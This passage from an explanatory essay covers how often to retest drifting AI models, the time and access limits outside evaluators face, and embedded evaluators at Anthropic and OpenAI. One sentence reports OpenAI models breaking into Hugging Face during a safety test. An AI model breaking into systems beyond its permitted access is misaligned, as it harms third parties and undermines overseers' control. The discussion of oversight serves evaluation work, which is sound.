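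For a shared model, the question is how often to run an expensive test. In a simple calculation, each test costs $c$ and fully corrects any drift, and the expected harm per day grows by $h$ for every day since the last test. With $T$ days between tests, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{hT}{2},$$

which is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2c/h}$. If a test costs \$20,000 and each day without one adds \$100 to the daily harm, the best interval is 20 days. If drift is a hundred times slower, it is 200 days. The square root is helpful here, because a developer who misjudges the rate of drift by a factor of four gets the interval wrong only by a factor of two. But the calculation assumes that a test finds the problem and that someone can fix it, and real tests often miss things.

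Outside testers are already short of time to test single releases. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some now have days instead of weeks to examine a model. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Larger tests use more computing, and new test material can be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, was asked for a harder security benchmark built on unpublished software flaws, each of which can cost \$50,000 to \$100,000.

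Testing also carries risks. The week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Testing capable agents more often would create more opportunities for such accidents.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that outside testers face short deadlines and limited access largely because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If so, cheaper tests would solve only part of the problem. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that outside testing should begin during training, since a misaligned model could do harm before any public release. There is an equally good reason to keep testing a learning agent after release, because its behaviour can still change, but testers have no extra time to do so.

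### Evaluators inside the companies

Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 could ease the problem of access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

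Evaluators based inside a company could run the same tests on each version, compare today's model with one from six months ago and look at incidents that never become public. They could also check whether the company has applied its own triggers for retesting honestly, which outsiders can hardly do. To do this, they would need saved versions of the system, timely notice of changes to models, prompts and memory software, and enough computing power to repeat old tests.

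A small team could not follow every change at a large developer, so it would have to choose which triggers to examine. The evaluators would also need the company's consent unless a law gave them a right to be there, and Chan's point about staying on good terms would still apply.

Evaluators of this kind could more easily study a shared model than the assistants people build on it. Ana's assistant might run on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, but its harness and files could belong to another company or sit on her own computer. In that case, an evaluator at the model's developer would never see the note about short replies. Someone would have to collect memories from consenting users or test the model with realistic invented ones.
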